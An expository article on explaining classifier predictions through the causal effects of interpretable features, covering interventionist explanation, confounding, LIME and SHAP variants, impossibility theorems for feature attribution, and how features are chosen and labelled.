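# Explaining Classifier Predictions by the Causal Effects of Interpretable Features

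## What a causal explanation of a prediction is

Causal explanation of predictions is a machine learning approach that accounts for a classifier's output by finding which properties of the input would change the output if they were different. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into kinds of bird or reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most classifiers for images and text are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical settings that no one chose by hand. People call these networks black boxes because someone who wants to know why a network labelled a photograph "sparrow" can often do little more than give it pictures and look at the outputs.

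Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by scoring parts of the input, such as patches of an image. A causal explanation describes whether the output would have been different if a feature a person could name had been different, for example if a striped wing had been plain.

### The classifier, its input and its features

The classifier is a function f. Its raw input X is the data it operates on directly, such as pixels or words. Its prediction is Ŷ = f(X), where the hat distinguishes the prediction from the true label Y. Interpretable features Z₁, Z₂ and so on are properties of the input that people can understand and could in principle change.

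In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) trained a network to sort bird photographs into nine groups. X is the grid of pixels, Y is the bird's true group, and Ŷ is the group the network predicts. The features, such as wing shape and back pattern, came with the photographs as annotations. A text classifier might predict from a restaurant review whether the diner gave a high rating. X is then the string of words, Y is the rating, and one feature is whether the review praises the food. This feature doesn't correspond to any particular word. "The lamb was perfect" and "go for the soup alone" both have it but share almost no vocabulary.

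Sani and colleagues give two reasons for explaining predictions in terms of features, even though f operates only on pixels or words. First, single pixels hardly matter. Changing one background pixel does nothing, but photographing the same subject against a different background may change the output dramatically. Second, features more often correspond to things that people in the field could act on.

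### What would have made a difference

The notion of explanation used here comes from the philosophy of science. In the mid-twentieth century, Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and the circumstances. A flagpole illustrates a problem with this view. We can deduce the length of its shadow from its height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and that deduction does seem to explain the shadow. But we can also use the same laws to deduce the pole's height from the shadow and the angle, and nobody thinks a pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives both this example and one from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. We can deduce that he won't become pregnant from the true premise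 that no man who takes the pills does, but the pills had nothing to do with it.

Replacing deduction with statistics doesn't help much. Correlation is symmetric, so it can't show whether the pole explains the shadow or the reverse. Different causal structures can also produce the same pattern of correlations. If B causes both A and C, or if A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are correlated, but not among cases with the same value of B. Without further assumptions, no amount of data on A, B and C can distinguish the two structures.

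James Woodward defines causes by what would happen under an intervention. In the version used in *Flagpoles anyone?* (Woodward, 2022), C causes E if and only if it is possible to intervene on C and E would change under some such intervention. An intervention is an outside manipulation that affects E, if at all, only through C. For example, shortening a flagpole shortens its shadow, but removing the shadow by blocking the sun with a barrier doesn't change the pole's height. The pole's height therefore explains the shadow's length, but not vice versa.

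On this account, a good explanation lets someone answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", a requirement that also excludes irrelevant facts like the pills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates this with the electric field around a charged wire. Bending the wire or changing its charge would alter the field, so shape and charge belong in the explanation. The wire's colour does not, because repainting it would leave the field unchanged. Sani and colleagues apply this directly to classifiers, where a feature helps explain Ŷ if some intervention on the feature would change the distribution of Ŷ.

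Woodward admits that the definition will not satisfy everybody. An intervention is itself a kind of cause, so the definition doesn't explain what causal direction is. Woodward looks for an explanation in certain patterns of statistical independence that accompany causal direction. Elliott and Lange (2021), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, doubt that causal direction rests on such patterns, and think any link between the two is contingent at best. This disagreement matters little for classifiers, because nobody disputes that a photograph affects the output of a program that processes it, rather than the reverse. The account can also allow for explanations that are not causal.

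### Observing and intervening

Calculating the answer to a "what would happen if" question requires a causal graph. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly influence the second. The arrows never form a loop. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that there is no direct influence.

Ice cream sales and violent crime are the stock example, and Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use it to separate observing from intervening. The two rise and fall together because hot weather raises both:

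sales ← temperature → crime

Someone who observes low ice cream sales can infer that the day is probably cool, and so that crime is probably down. Shutting all the ice cream shops also makes sales low, but sales then no longer depend on the weather. This removes the arrow from temperature to sales from the graph, leaving nothing to connect sales to crime. The intervention is written do(sales = low). The probability of crime *given* low sales describes the days on which sales happen to be low, while the probability of crime given *do*(sales = low) describes all days if someone forced sales to be low on every one. When a common cause makes these probabilities differ, as temperature does here, the relation is confounded and the common cause is the confounder.

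For a feature Z that is either present (1) or absent (0), the average causal effect on the prediction is

ACE = E[Ŷ | do(Z = 1)] − E[Ŷ | do(Z = 0)]

where E stands for the average over the population. If Ŷ is the predicted probability of a high rating and Z is praise for the food, an effect of 0.2 means this: putting such praise into every review would give an average prediction 20 percentage points higher than taking it out of every review. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, call this quantity the causal concept effect, and they make explicit that its value depends on the process that turns features into inputs. The association between feature and prediction has the same form without the do:

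E[Ŷ | Z = 1] − E[Ŷ | Z = 0]

Often nobody can intervene, and all there is to go on is a table of recorded cases. Sometimes that is enough. A back-door path is a route through the graph from Z to Ŷ that begins with an arrow *into* Z, like the route from sales back to temperature and on to crime. It transmits correlation but no influence. Suppose that the recorded variables W block every back-door path, and that none of them lies downstream of Z. Suppose also that both values of Z occur at every value of W. Then

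E[Ŷ | do(Z = z)] = Σ_w E[Ŷ | Z = z, W = w] × P(W = w)

Adjusting for W means comparing only cases with the same W, then averaging over W according to how common each value is in the whole population. Holding a variable fixed usually blocks the paths through it. But if two arrows of a path point into the variable, holding it fixed opens that path, so adjusting for every available variable is a bad policy.

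Pearl and colleagues work through a case with 700 patients, half of whom took a drug. The drug looks harmful overall, because 78% of those who took it recovered, against 83% of those who didn't. But those who took it recovered more often among both men (93% against 87%) and women (73% against 69%). The comparison reverses because women recovered less often than men with or without the drug, and they made up 263 of the 350 patients who took it but only 80 of the 350 who didn't. Weighting the rates for men and women by their shares of all 700 patients gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if no one does. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points, whereas the raw comparison showed a loss of about the same size.

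### From the label to the prediction

To apply any of this to a classifier, one needs a graph of where its inputs come from. Sani and colleagues assume a chain:

Y → Z → X → Ŷ

The true label influences the features, as pneumonia brings about findings on an X-ray. The features produce the raw input: plumage and lighting, by way of a camera, determine the pixels. Then f maps the pixels to a prediction. Features may also influence one another. In equations,

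Zᵢ = gᵢ(Y, other features, noise)

Xⱼ = hⱼ(features, noise)

Ŷ = f(X)

with all the noise terms independent of each other. The last line has no noise in it.

The scheme assumes that the label *causes* the picture, which may sound backwards. Goyal and colleagues, who start from a similar scheme, make this plausible with an example from handwriting, in which a person's intention to write a 7 causes a hand movement that leaves an image of a 7. The assumption is easy to accept for species and diseases. It is harder to accept for reviews if Y is a tag that an annotator chose after reading the text, because then the text came first. What follows still holds in that case, because it requires only that the features have a common cause, and the diner's evening can be that cause instead of the label.

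Take two features that Y influences. Z₁ affects pixels to which f responds. Z₂ affects only pixels that make no difference to f. Then no route of forward arrows leads from Z₂ to Ŷ, and changing Z₂ changes nothing. But there is a back-door path,

Z₂ ← Y → Z₁ → X → Ŷ

and so Z₂ and Ŷ will usually correlate, perhaps strongly.

Goyal and colleagues built a case of this kind. Each image contained one bar, labelled 0 if it was horizontal and 1 if it was vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the trained network gave the same prediction for any two images that differed only in colour, so the effect of colour was zero. Suppose that both orientations are equally common and the network always gets them right. The average prediction is then 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red bars, so colour is associated with a difference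 of 0.8 in the prediction despite having no effect on it. Adjusting for orientation removes this difference, because the network predicts 1 for vertical bars and 0 for horizontal bars, whatever their colour.

This is all consistent with f being a fixed function. The pixels determine the prediction, so nothing can confound the relation between X and Ŷ. The confounding arises earlier, from how features occur together in the world or in a dataset. If bicycles mostly appear in photographs with cars, then cars will be correlated with the output "bicycle", even if editing out every car would hardly change the network's output.

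Adjusting for the pixels does not solve the problem, even if X is recorded in full. X lies downstream of the features, and inputs with identical pixels get identical predictions, so every feature would appear to have no effect. Adjusting for the label Y works in the graph with two features, but not when another common cause is unrecorded. Suppose a species has brighter plumage in spring, when the light is also stronger, and f responds to the light and not to the plumage. If neither the season nor the light was recorded, plumage will correlate with the prediction even among birds of a single species. This situation is normal, because whoever lists the features can't know that the list is complete. For this reason, Sani and colleagues use FCI (Fast Causal Inference), an algorithm for inferring causal graphs that allows for hidden confounders.

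### Many predictions or one

An average causal effect describes how a classifier behaves over a population of inputs. A hospital deciding whether to use a pneumonia classifier would want to know this, but it may not answer a patient's question about a single scan. Suppose that mentioning low prices raises the predicted rating for reviews of noodle bars and lowers it by the same amount for reviews of grand restaurants. If there are equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, even though the mention changes the predicted rating of every review.

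In the notation of Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, the effect on one case i is a difference between two potential outcomes,

Ŷᵢ(1) − Ŷᵢ(0)

where Ŷᵢ(1) is the prediction that case i would get with the feature present and Ŷᵢ(0) the prediction it would get with the feature absent. The average causal effect is the mean of these differences. In medicine the individual difference is generally out of reach, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and the other outcome never happens. Statisticians therefore mostly settle for averages, over everyone or over a subgroup with some characteristic in common.

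The two questions also differ in what they take as given. Wang and colleagues repeat an example in which someone offers $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. The player calls heads and loses. As a policy, calling heads is no better or worse than calling tails, so its effect is zero. But given how this coin landed, calling tails would have won $10,000. Questions about a single prediction are usually of this second, counterfactual kind. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph "sparrow", we might ask what it would have predicted if this bird's wing had been plain and its pose and the light had stayed the same.

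A classifier is easier to study than a patient in this respect, because anyone with access to f can run it on both the photograph and a version with the plain wing, then subtract one prediction from the other. But someone has to produce the second photograph, keeping the pose, the light and the other incidental details of the original. They also have to decide whether the bird's other features should stay the same when the wing changes. Goyal and colleagues assume that one feature can change while the rest stay the same, but they note that this may fail when features exclude each other, because adding one then means removing another.

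## What LIME and SHAP measure

Attribution methods run the classifier on altered versions of an input, so they partly resemble causal explanation. Whether their scores are causal effects depends on which parts of the input they alter and what they replace those parts with.

### LIME

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs for many variations of the input x.

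LIME starts by dividing x into parts that a person can recognise. In a review these are words, and in an image they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A string of ones and zeros, the interpretable representation, records which parts are present, so the original input is all ones. LIME then removes parts at random, by deleting words or painting superpixels grey, and runs f on each result. An altered input z gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, usually

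π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where the user chooses σ. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g to the outputs by minimising

Σ_z π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

where z′ is the string of ones and zeros for z. To keep the result readable, only a few parts may have coefficients other than zero. These coefficients are the explanation.

Suppose a classifier's predicted probability of a high rating is 0.7 for the review "not bad", 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.5 for an empty review. If all four inputs have equal weight, the best linear fit has a coefficient of 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". If the one-word reviews instead have half the weight of the full review, and the empty review a tenth, the coefficients become 0.46 and 0.16, so "bad" now appears to raise the predicted rating. Neither fit is mistaken. They differ because adding "bad" to "not" raises the output from 0.4 to 0.7, while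 adding it to an empty review lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1. A linear model has only one coefficient for both effects, and its value depends on the weights.

### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, takes its compromise from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Each member's share is the amount by which the proceeds rise when that member joins, averaged over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time.

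In SHAP, the members are the n parts of the input, and v(S) is the model's output when only the parts in the set S are present. The score for part i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In "not bad", adding "not" first changes the output from 0.5 to 0.4, and adding it second changes the output from 0.1 to 0.7. The score for "not" is the average of these changes, −0.1 and 0.6, which is 0.25. The same calculation gives −0.05 for "bad". The two scores add up to 0.2, the difference between the outputs for the whole review and the empty one. This property is called completeness.

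The number of sets doubles with each additional part, so programs usually work with a sample of them. One such program, Kernel SHAP, uses a weighted linear fit much like LIME's. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the weights that make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values. A set T of present parts gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |T|) × |T| × (n − |T|) ]

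where C(n, |T|) is the number of sets of that size. Unlike LIME's weights, these leave the user nothing to choose.

### What replaces an absent input

Deleting a word from a text is easy, but most models for tabular data need a number in every column. SHAP therefore averages the model's output over possible values of the absent columns, and the result depends on where those values come from.

Suppose a model predicts a disease from whether a person smokes (X₁) and whether they carry a lighter (X₂). Half the people smoke, and the smokers are exactly the people who carry lighters. The model outputs 1 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers, whether or not they carry a lighter, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Janzing and colleagues use the same function and distribution, but without the smoking example.

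For a smoker with a lighter, the output is ½ on average when neither column is present and 1 when smoking is present. The two versions of SHAP disagree about the output when only the lighter is present. The conditional version fills in smoking from people who carry lighters:

v({2}) = E[f(X₁, 1) | X₂ = 1] = 1

All of those people smoke, so the lighter's score is

φ₂ = ½ × [(1 − ½) + (1 − 1)] = ¼

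The marginal version fills in smoking from everyone:

v({2}) = E[f(X₁, 1)] = ½

φ₂ = ½ × [(½ − ½) + (1 − 1)] = 0

Smoking then gets the whole difference of ½. So the conditional version gives the lighter a positive score even though f doesn't depend on it, while the marginal version gives it zero.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. Because these are hard to estimate, they approximated them with marginal averages, which they justified by assuming that the inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should be defined with marginal averages, and that attempts to improve it by estimating conditional averages more accurately make it worse.

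Computing the marginal scores requires running the model on smokers without lighters, who don't exist in this population. A second model whose output depends only on the lighter would agree with the first on every actual person, but its marginal scores would be 0 for smoking and ½ for the lighter. The conditional scores are ¼ and ¼ for both models. Marginal scores therefore depend on how a model treats combinations that its training data never contained, where its behaviour may be arbitrary. This is useful to someone who wants to know how a particular program works, because they want to detect differences like the one between these two models, but it is a weakness for someone who wants to know which columns carry information about the disease. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such methods that scores have meaning only relative to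 assumptions like these, and they want researchers to report those assumptions.

### Interventions on a program's inputs

Janzing and colleagues have a causal argument for the marginal version, and it is the best defence of attribution. They distinguish facts about a person from entries in a program. Whether someone smokes is one thing, and the value in the program's smoking column is another. The two normally agree, but anybody can type in a different value. Doing so changes nothing about the person and leaves the lighter column as it was. Therefore

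E[Ŷ | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where X_rest stands for the remaining inputs, drawn from their usual joint distribution. The right-hand side is v(S) in the marginal version. Each marginal SHAP score is thus an average of differences between interventions.

The argument's only causal premise is that a program's inputs cause its output. It doesn't matter why smoking and lighters go together, even if the reason is an unrecorded common cause. In terms of back-door adjustment, every path from one input to the output, other than the direct one through f, goes through another input, and the analyst has a record of every input.

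The same paper also compares the two versions on linear models. It takes the correct score for an input to be its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its mean. In repeated runs on simulated data and smartphone measurements, the marginal scores came closer to this standard. But for a linear model the marginal definition gives exactly this score, so the experiments can't show which definition is right, and the case for the marginal version depends on the causal argument.

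### Letting one feature influence another

Typing "no" into the smoking column changes only that column. A person who actually stopped smoking might also stop carrying a lighter, which would change the output of a model that uses the lighter column. To include such knock-on effects in the scores, *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) keeps Shapley's formula but defines v(S) as the expected output if someone intervened on the features in S and the other features responded.

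Suppose smoking causes people to carry lighters, but giving someone a lighter doesn't make them smoke. For a smoker with a lighter, the table lists smoking's score and then the lighter's.

| Version | Output depends only on smoking | Output depends only on the lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |
| Marginal | ½ and 0 | 0 and ½ |
| Causal | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |

In the bottom right cell, smoking gets a score of ¼ even though f doesn't use the smoking column, because making someone smoke also makes them carry a lighter. Heskes and colleagues divide each score into a direct and an indirect contribution, and here smoking's contribution is entirely indirect.

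Unlike marginal SHAP, causal Shapley values require knowledge of how the features influence one another in the world. Heskes and colleagues represent this knowledge with causal chain graphs, which put groups of features in causal order but don't have to specify the direction of every arrow within a group.

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn the graph from data instead. They use the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes the line between any pair that statistical tests find independent, given some set of the others. It then turns as many of the remaining lines into arrows as the pattern of independence allows. Several graphs usually fit the result. A second algorithm, IDA (Intervention calculus when the DAG is Absent), uses regression to estimate the strength of each arrow in each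 of these graphs.

Causal SHAP multiplies the average strengths along each path from a feature to the real outcome and adds up the paths, which gives a total effect Wᵢ. It uses the graph to fill in absent features, so that their values fit those of their causes. It also multiplies each feature's Shapley score by

γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σⱼ |Wⱼ|

and finally rescales all the scores so that they add up to f(x) − E[f(X)].

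Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on simulated data in which smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and both lead people to drink more coffee. Coffee has no effect on the risk, and Causal SHAP gave it a score of 0, whereas Kernel SHAP gave it 1.95. The reference scores for smoking and stress, 5.22 and 0.25, came from running SHAP with those two features alone. Causal SHAP gave them 5.35 and 0.26, and Kernel SHAP gave them 3.24 and 0.36. The paper reports root mean squared errors of 0.0167 for Causal SHAP and 3.92 for Kernel SHAP, but these figures are sums of squared errors. The correct values are about 0.09 and 1.40, so Causal SHAP's error is still much smaller.

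Causal SHAP's lead largely disappears on medical data. The test gave a model the highest-scoring features first and measured how well it could then predict. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Causal SHAP reached 0.859 and Kernel SHAP 0.855 on irritable bowel syndrome data, and they reached 0.627 and 0.626 on colorectal cancer data. Each method's results varied by about 0.015 to 0.03 over five runs, so these differences are not evidence that either method is better.

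A more basic problem is that the weight γᵢ depends on a feature's effect on lung cancer, not on the model's *prediction* of lung cancer. If coffee has no path to the disease in the graph, its score is 0 by construction, even if changing the coffee column would change the model's output. This may well have happened in the simulation. If Kernel SHAP ran in its usual marginal form, then by the argument of Janzing and colleagues, coffee's score of 1.95 indicates that the trained model did respond to coffee. Causal SHAP would hide this from someone checking the model for spurious influences.

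Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that every question about explanation requires a causal model of the relevant system, and separates questions about the world from questions about the classifier. Causal SHAP combines the two, since it addresses a question about the causes of cancer but measures the answer in units of a classifier's output.

### Features that are not inputs

Janzing and colleagues' defence works because a user can set the inputs of f directly. A network that takes pixels has no input for "striped wing". SHAP can still score the pixels, and the marginal scores are still averages of interventions, but only on pixels. Adding up these scores does not give the effect of a wing's pattern, because the wing's shape affects many of the same pixels.

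If an analyst instead trained a second model to predict Ŷ from the recorded features and applied SHAP to it, SHAP would measure the effects of interventions on the second model, not on the network. In the earlier example of the coloured bars, the network's output averaged 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones. A second model trained on colour alone would output exactly these averages. For a green bar, SHAP would give colour a score of 0.4, although repainting the bar would not change the network's output.

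Sani and colleagues show that recording more features may not be enough. They consider a label Y, three features and a prediction. With every coefficient set to 1 for simplicity, the equations are

Z₂ = Y + noise

Z₃ = Y + noise

Z₁ = Y + Z₂ + Z₃ + noise

Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂

Let Y and the three noise terms be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let μ₀, μ₁ and μ₂ all be 1. Then every feature has mean 0, and the covariance of Z₁ and Z₃ is 4.

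Consider a case in which Z₁ has exactly its average value, z₁ = E[Z₁] = 0. If the analyst has recorded all three features, the marginal Shapley value of Z₁ in this case is

φ₁ = −½ × μ₀ × Cov(Z₁, Z₃) = −2

Z₁ gets a nonzero score even though its value is average, because its product with Z₃ adds 4 to the average prediction. The product has this effect because Z₁ and Z₃ tend to be high together and low together. Setting Z₁ to 0 removes this contribution. In half of the possible orders, Z₁ is fixed before Z₃, and the output falls by 4. In the other half, fixing Z₃ has already removed the contribution, so fixing Z₁ doesn't change the output.

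Now suppose that the analyst never recorded Z₃ and adjusts only for Z₂. Sani and colleagues calculate that the score becomes

(z₁ − E[Z₁]) × (μ₀z₃ + μ₁)

which is 0 in this case. Z₁ would appear to be irrelevant to a prediction that it influences.

There is a slip here, because the formula still contains z₃, which the analyst doesn't know. The calculation holds Z₃ at its actual value when it should average over it. An analyst with data on only Z₁, Z₂ and Ŷ would estimate the average prediction for each pair of values, which in this example is

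½z₁² − ½z₁z₂ + z₁ + z₂

The marginal Shapley value of Z₁ for this function is −5, not 0, when z₁ is 0. Since −5 is even further than 0 from the correct value of −2, the example still supports the paper's conclusion. The paper mentions newer versions of Shapley values that allow for hidden confounders, but these need the correct causal graph, which nobody has in this setting.

### Impossibility theorems

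*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some common questions, SHAP scores can be no better than guessing, even when the scored parts are the model's own inputs.

Suppose, for example, that three loan models use only an applicant's income. Incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100 thousand dollars, and the applicant earns 50 thousand. Model A's output rises steadily from 0.25 at the lowest income to 0.75 at the highest, model B's falls steadily from 0.75 to 0.25, and model C's is always 0.5. All three models give this applicant 0.5, which is also their average output, so income gets a SHAP score of 0 in each case. But a small raise would help the applicant under model A, hurt them under model B and make no difference under model C.

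Nonzero scores are no more helpful. If we lower each model's output by 0.25 for incomes below 20 thousand, the average output falls by 0.05 and all three scores become 0.05, even though the outputs stay the same for people who earn about 50 thousand.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores. Both conditions hold for marginal SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a line from a reference input to x. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the difference in output.

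Suppose that someone wants to use the scores to decide between two hypotheses about how f responds to changes in one input near x, for example whether the output rises with income. There are two conditions. The population that the method averages over must include values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough that, whatever a model does inside the neighbourhood, its outputs elsewhere can still vary freely enough to produce the same scores. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Then for any way of deciding from the scores,

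sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the probability of accepting the hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. The proof works like the loan example. If a model for which the hypothesis is true has the same scores as one for which it is false, any decision rule based on the scores must accept it with the same probability for both.

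As Janzing and colleagues argue, a marginal SHAP score is an average of interventions. But those interventions compare the applicant's income with incomes from the whole population, while the applicant wants to know what a small raise would do.

The theorem is about the worst case, which may not be typical of the models people train. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) offers some evidence from 100 sentences, comparing SHAP scores for a model's internal features with the effects of switching those features off. Scores for the individual sentence predicted the direction of the effects better than scores averaged over many sentences. But they were no better at ranking the features active in a sentence by importance.

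Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, come closest to a reply. They accept the negative results but attribute them to the complexity of the models rather than to "bad" explanation algorithms. They define an explanation as informative if someone who already knows the prediction for x can use it to narrow down how the model could classify other inputs. SHAP scores are uninformative if all one knows about the model is that it is a decision tree, which could be of any depth, but become informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Similarly, an explanation that consists of a similar input with a different prediction is uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. So replacing scores with altered inputs doesn't by itself solve the problem, at least for someone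 who sees only one altered input.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it orders every pair of inputs. Equally good models can differ in which of two such inputs they rely on more, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between models. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about the world from whichever model they happened to train, but it matters less for explaining one particular classifier, because the ranking doesn't need to hold for any other.

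Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on inputs relevant to that question. For the loan applicant, this could mean entering incomes of $51,000, $52,000 and $55,000 and seeing how the output changes.

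## Choosing and obtaining the interpretable features

To estimate the effect of a wing's pattern on a network's predictions, someone first has to define the feature and record its value for every photograph. Any mistake at this stage carries over into the estimated effects.

### What a feature must satisfy

A feature's causal effect is the difference between the classifier's outputs under two interventions on that feature, so the feature needs at least two values that somebody could bring about. Fluid in a lung qualifies, because a radiologist knows what the same chest would look like without it. "Looks ill" is a poor feature, because we wouldn't know what to change in the picture to make the patient look well.

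Sani and colleagues treat a feature as a fact about the bird that helps determine the pixels the camera records. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, treat it as a function of the pixels. They hold that pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause them. Intervening on a feature then means replacing the image with one in which that feature has a new value and the other relevant features keep their old ones. Sometimes no such image exists. The two views differ when a branch hides a striped wing. On the first view, the bird still has the feature, but the stripes can't affect the prediction.

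Features must also be able to vary separately. Chalupka and colleagues point out that x and 2x cannot be two distinct causal variables. Suppose one column gives wing length in centimetres and another gives it in inches. No intervention can change one without the other. Once either length is known, the other adds no information about the prediction, so an algorithm that looks for such independence could conclude that wing length doesn't matter. Sani and colleagues therefore assume that no recorded feature determines the value of another.

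### Ambiguous manipulations

A feature can meet both conditions and still have no definite effect, because there may be several ways to set it to the same value. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their invented example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers know only about total cholesterol. The shares of people given below are calculated from the example's probabilities.

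| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

The overall risk is about 48%, and among people with medium total cholesterol it is about 61%. If a doctor set everyone's total to medium, the risk would rise to 80% if the treatment produced high LDL and low HDL, and fall to 10% if it produced high HDL and low LDL. A randomised trial of one drug would give a clear result for that drug, but it wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would change the risk differently. Spirtes and Scheines think an honest answer is either the whole range or "can't tell".

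In a second version, the risk depends only on the total: 10% if it is low, 30% if medium and 80% if high. Setting the total to medium now has a definite effect on heart disease, however the doctor does it. It still has no definite effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone. So whether a feature is ambiguous depends on the outcome, and a feature that explains one classifier well may be ambiguous for another.

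Image features can also be too coarse to have a single effect. Sani and colleagues merged grey, black and brown into a single dark colour when preparing their bird data. Suppose that a network gives the label "crow" a probability of 0.8 if the wing is black and 0.1 if it is brown. The effect of making the wing dark then depends on which dark colour is used. The absence of a feature is often ambiguous too, since a wing without stripes could be plain or spotted.

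One remedy is to specify the mixture, such as black and brown in the proportions in which they occur among the photographs. The effect is then well defined, but only for that mixture. The other remedy is to split the feature into more values, but Sani and colleagues had good reason to merge them. With too many values, some combinations rarely or never occur in the data, which leaves little or nothing to compare.

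### Annotators, parts and detectors

The most direct way to get features is from people who know the subject. The bird photographs came with such annotations, and for the X-rays Sani and colleagues used findings that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. These labels are expensive, and most datasets don't have them.

Words and superpixels are easy to obtain, because a program can tell without error whether a word occurs in a review. But they often aren't the features people want to know about. When Sani and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP on their bird classifier, the highlighted regions mostly covered the bird, so it was unclear whether the wing's shape or its pattern mattered.

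A third option is to train a detector on examples that people have labelled and let it label the rest. This reduces the labelling people have to do, but a detector may respond to more than the feature it is named after. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe a detector for "young" that also picks up the name of a basketball team on someone's clothes, because the name helps to predict whether the person is male. They call this leakage. An estimated effect of "young" would then partly be an effect of the team name.

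### Labelling by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to do the labelling, and often to choose the features too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, do both with a system called COAT (Causal representation Assistant). A language model reads a few reviews, grouped by rating, and proposes features with written criteria. In reviews of apples, one feature might be 1 if the reviewer likes the sweetness, −1 if the sweetness disappoints them and 0 if they don't mention it. A second model labels every review. A causal discovery algorithm, usually FCI, then finds which features carry information about the rating that the others lack. Finally, COAT shows the first model some reviews from the group whose ratings the features explain worst, and the model proposes more features. To explain a classifier, one would replace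 the ratings with its predictions.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 200 apple reviews that GPT-4 wrote from known feature values. Five features were enough to account for the rating, and a sixth, juiciness, was a decoy. With GPT-4o, every feature that COAT kept was one of the five, compared with 37% of the features the same model proposed when it had only a description of the task.

Other systems differ mainly in which model labels the features. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), the language model being explained also extracts and labels the features, so that they reflect what that model detects in a text. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses an auxiliary model, which may differ from the model being explained. For images, *OCCAM* (2026) has a multimodal model propose features without a fixed list and then locates them in the picture.

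Debole and colleagues checked labels from three models that take both images and text against human annotations. In each cell below, the first figure is precision (the share of "present" labels that are correct) and the second is recall (the share of actual occurrences that the model found).

| Model | Birds | Faces | Computer-drawn shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53%, 58% | 58%, 65% | 32%, 30% |
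| Grounding DINO | 97%, 90% | 56%, 54% | 18%, 64% |
| LLaVA | 92%, 66% | 69%, 67% | 13%, 13% |

The shapes had the worst results, which is odd because their features are simple ones like "red" and "sphere". Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings were too unlike the models' training images. All three models are small by current standards and newer ones probably do better, but the differences between columns are a reason to check labels on the data at hand rather than rely on a model's performance on other data.

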